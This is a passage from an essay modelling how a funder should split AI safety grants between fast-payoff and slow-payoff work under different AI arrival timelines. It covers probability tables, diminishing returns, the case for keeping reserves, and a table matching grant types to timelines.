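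A funder that finds both medians equally believable should average each grant's chances under the two. The fast grant gets (0.758 + 0.912) ÷ 2, or 83 percent, and the slow one gets (0.0625 + 0.397) ÷ 2, or 23 percent, so the ratio is 3.6.

| Median arrival | 2-year lag | 6-year lag | 20-year lag | How much more the 20-year grant must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | 13% | 0.1% | About 500 times |
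| 5 years | 76% | 44% | 6% | 12 times |
| 15 years | 91% | 76% | 40% | 2.3 times |
| 30 years | 95% | 87% | 63% | 1.5 times |
| 5 or 15 years, equally likely | 83% | 60% | 23% | 3.6 times |

Most of the slow grant's chance of success comes from the case where AI arrives late, so the grant stays fairly attractive as long as the funder takes that case seriously. Averaging the two ratios, 12 and 2.3, to get about 7 would therefore be a mistake.

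The expert panel's 35 percent chance of arrival by 2040 corresponds to a median arrival a little over 20 years away. Someone who believed the panel would need a slow grant to be worth only about 1.7 times as much as a fast one to justify choosing it.

### Where the model can mislead

The constant yearly chance is the least realistic assumption for anyone who agrees with the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters see a large chance that AI arrives in 2027. Suppose a funder sees a 50 percent chance of arrival within a year, and otherwise expects a median wait of another 15 years. The ratio is then only 2.3. If AI arrives within a year, both the two-year and the twenty-year grant come too late, so that possibility does not affect the choice between them, but it favours work that can show results within months.

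The model also treats a grant as worthless if AI arrives before the grant matures, but politics may continue after that. Judges might face more AI cases than before, and a legislature might still be passing laws. If both grants keep 30 percent of their value when they mature after AI arrives, then with a five-year median the slow grant is worth 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.94, or 34 percent of its full value, and the fast one is worth 83 percent. The ratio between the two percentages drops from 12 to 2.4.

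Whether 30 percent is reasonable depends on which stage of AI's arrival the funder fears. Mowshowitz distinguishes several dates that people often confuse, including when an AI has a given ability, when it changes the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. Only the last would certainly make a law professor's work useless. A funder mainly worried about losing control of AI should care most about that date, which may come well after the dates forecasters usually predict.

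Slow programmes also produce some value early. A professor can advise a legislator in the first year, long before any student becomes a judge. If a tenth of the slow grant's value arrives within two years, the original ratio of 12 falls below 6.

Additional money usually achieves less than the first money did. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, a 2026 post on the EA Forum, reports that Coefficient Giving had lowered the minimum return it accepts from 2,000 to 1,000 times its benchmark. The post is about global health, but returns also fall in AI safety once the best projects have enough money.

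Diminishing returns make it unwise to put everything into fast work, even on short timelines. Suppose that every doubling of the money spent on one kind of work adds the same amount of value, and that fast and slow work are equally valuable if they mature in time. The best split then matches the ratios above:

- With a five-year median, 92 percent goes to fast work and 8 percent to slow work.
- With equal belief in both medians, the split is 78 and 22 percent.
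- With a fifteen-year median, it is 70 and 30 percent.

Eight percent of $1 billion a year is $80 million. A funder of Coefficient Giving's size could therefore expect AI quite soon and still spend more on slow work than Olin did at its peak, adjusted for inflation, if it could find enough good slow projects.

Some advocates think fast work has plenty of room to grow. A post in the newsletter The Counterfactual argues that AI safety research can't absorb billions, because only a few thousand people work in the field, while the media and politics can absorb billions immediately. They can spend the money, but the amount they can spend is a poor measure of what it would achieve. The post's own example, a documentary about AI with an Oscar-winning director, earned only $713,480 in American cinemas. The post proposes making films for streaming services, where a documentary about social media reached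 100 million households. That might work, though even a large audience may not change how it votes.

Fast work may also matter more if AI comes soon, because governments and companies will be less prepared and fewer other people will have had time to help. If success is worth three times as much under the five-year median as under the fifteen-year one, the ratio with equal belief in the two medians rises from 3.6 to about 5.5. But if AI comes very soon, there might be too little time for anything to help. Mowshowitz has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027.

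The two kinds of work also affect each other. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or slow down, and a successful campaign for that would give every slow project more time. If the campaign halved the yearly chance of arrival, a median of 5 years would become 10, and the slow grant's chance of maturing first would rise from 6 to 25 percent.

### A team for short timelines

Coefficient Giving has divided this problem between teams. In 2025 Claire Zabel, who had previously run its capacity-building work, launched a team to work out what the organisation should do if transformative AI arrives within a few years. According to Coefficient Giving's *Claire Zabel*, the team looks for and carries out new projects that would be especially helpful in that case. Each of the other AI teams covers a subject and hedges across different arrival dates.

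Dividing the money lets a separate team plan for AI arriving early, without having to defend projects that would look wasteful if it took twenty years. If every grantmaker planned for an average arrival date, say eight years away, they might choose many projects that are too slow if AI arrives early and too modest if it arrives late.

Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing decisive happens in 2027. Coefficient Giving's teams could together avoid both problems. Whether they do depends on their budgets, and Coefficient Giving does not give the new team's budget in its announcement. The head of its AI grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner than they once did, but is uncertain, and thinks most of the organisation's work would be worth doing even if timelines are long.

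### Spending now or keeping reserves

Coefficient Giving values money today above money in two years because its grantees need time to hire and plan. Delay also makes a grant less likely to mature in time. In the model, with a five-year median timeline, delaying any grant by two years cuts that chance by 24 percent, whether the grant's lag is two years or twenty. To make up for the delay, invested money would have to grow by about 15 percent a year, which would take investment luck like Olin's. With a fifteen-year median, growth of just under 5 percent a year would be enough.

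The best reason to hold some money back is that some good opportunities will appear later. A funder may learn next year that a neglected kind of research works, or a crisis may make a legislature willing to act. Coefficient Giving is already short of staff time, and making grants faster than staff can examine proposals would produce more bad grants. As AI does more of the work, a dollar could also buy more safety research in 2028 than in 2026, though 2028 may be too late.

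Reserves also protect grantees if donors lose money. The EA Forum post about GiveWell quotes Coefficient Giving's warning that much of its expected future funding depends on "some extremely volatile assets", which the post takes to mean wealth from AI. The Counterfactual calls for spending billions at once, but it also proposes putting some of the remaining money into an endowment that could support the field for years without new donations.

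Shares in AI companies would probably rise fastest if advanced AI arrived soon, which is when a funder with short timelines would want more money. But if progress stalled, the shares might crash just as slow work became more useful, so a reserve for a law school programme should hold other assets.

Tuna's regret about lead is a warning against holding back too much money. Her advisers had a sensible reason to wait, and children were exposed to lead in the meantime. A funder can limit this risk by deciding in advance what it is waiting to learn and when it will spend the money anyway.

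### Which grants suit which timelines

The lags in the next table are rough judgements based on the conservative programmes and recent AI policy work. A good grant in any row could take longer.

| Kind of grant | Likely payoff lag | Timelines it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring current AI models | Months to 2 years | Short |
| Protecting AI models from theft | 1 to 3 years | Short |
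| Election spending | Months to 2 years | Short |
| Drafting bills and advising officials | Months to 2 years | Both |
| Public data on AI progress | Months to 3 years | Both |
| Courses for judges and officials | 1 to 3 years | Both, if repeated |
| Training and mentoring researchers | 1 to 5 years | Both |
| Law firms that bring test cases | 6 to 14 years | Mostly long |
| Student societies | 3 to 40 years | Mostly long |
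| University centres and professorships | 10 to 30 years | Long |

Some fast work suits only short timelines because its results go out of date. A test written for this year's models may be useless in five years, though the people who wrote it will have learned something. Protecting AI models and training methods from theft is especially urgent on the AI Futures Project's forecast. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trained an automated AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model. On long timelines, companies and governments would have more time to improve their security without a philanthropist's help.

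Draft laws and researcher training are good choices for a funder who can't decide between short and long AI timelines, because people can update both. A bill that fails in 2027 can be reintroduced in 2032, and a researcher who trained on today's models can move on to later ones.

A slow programme can also include faster work. A new university centre for AI law might need twenty years to influence the courts through its graduates, but it could teach sitting judges much sooner, as Manne's centre in Miami did.
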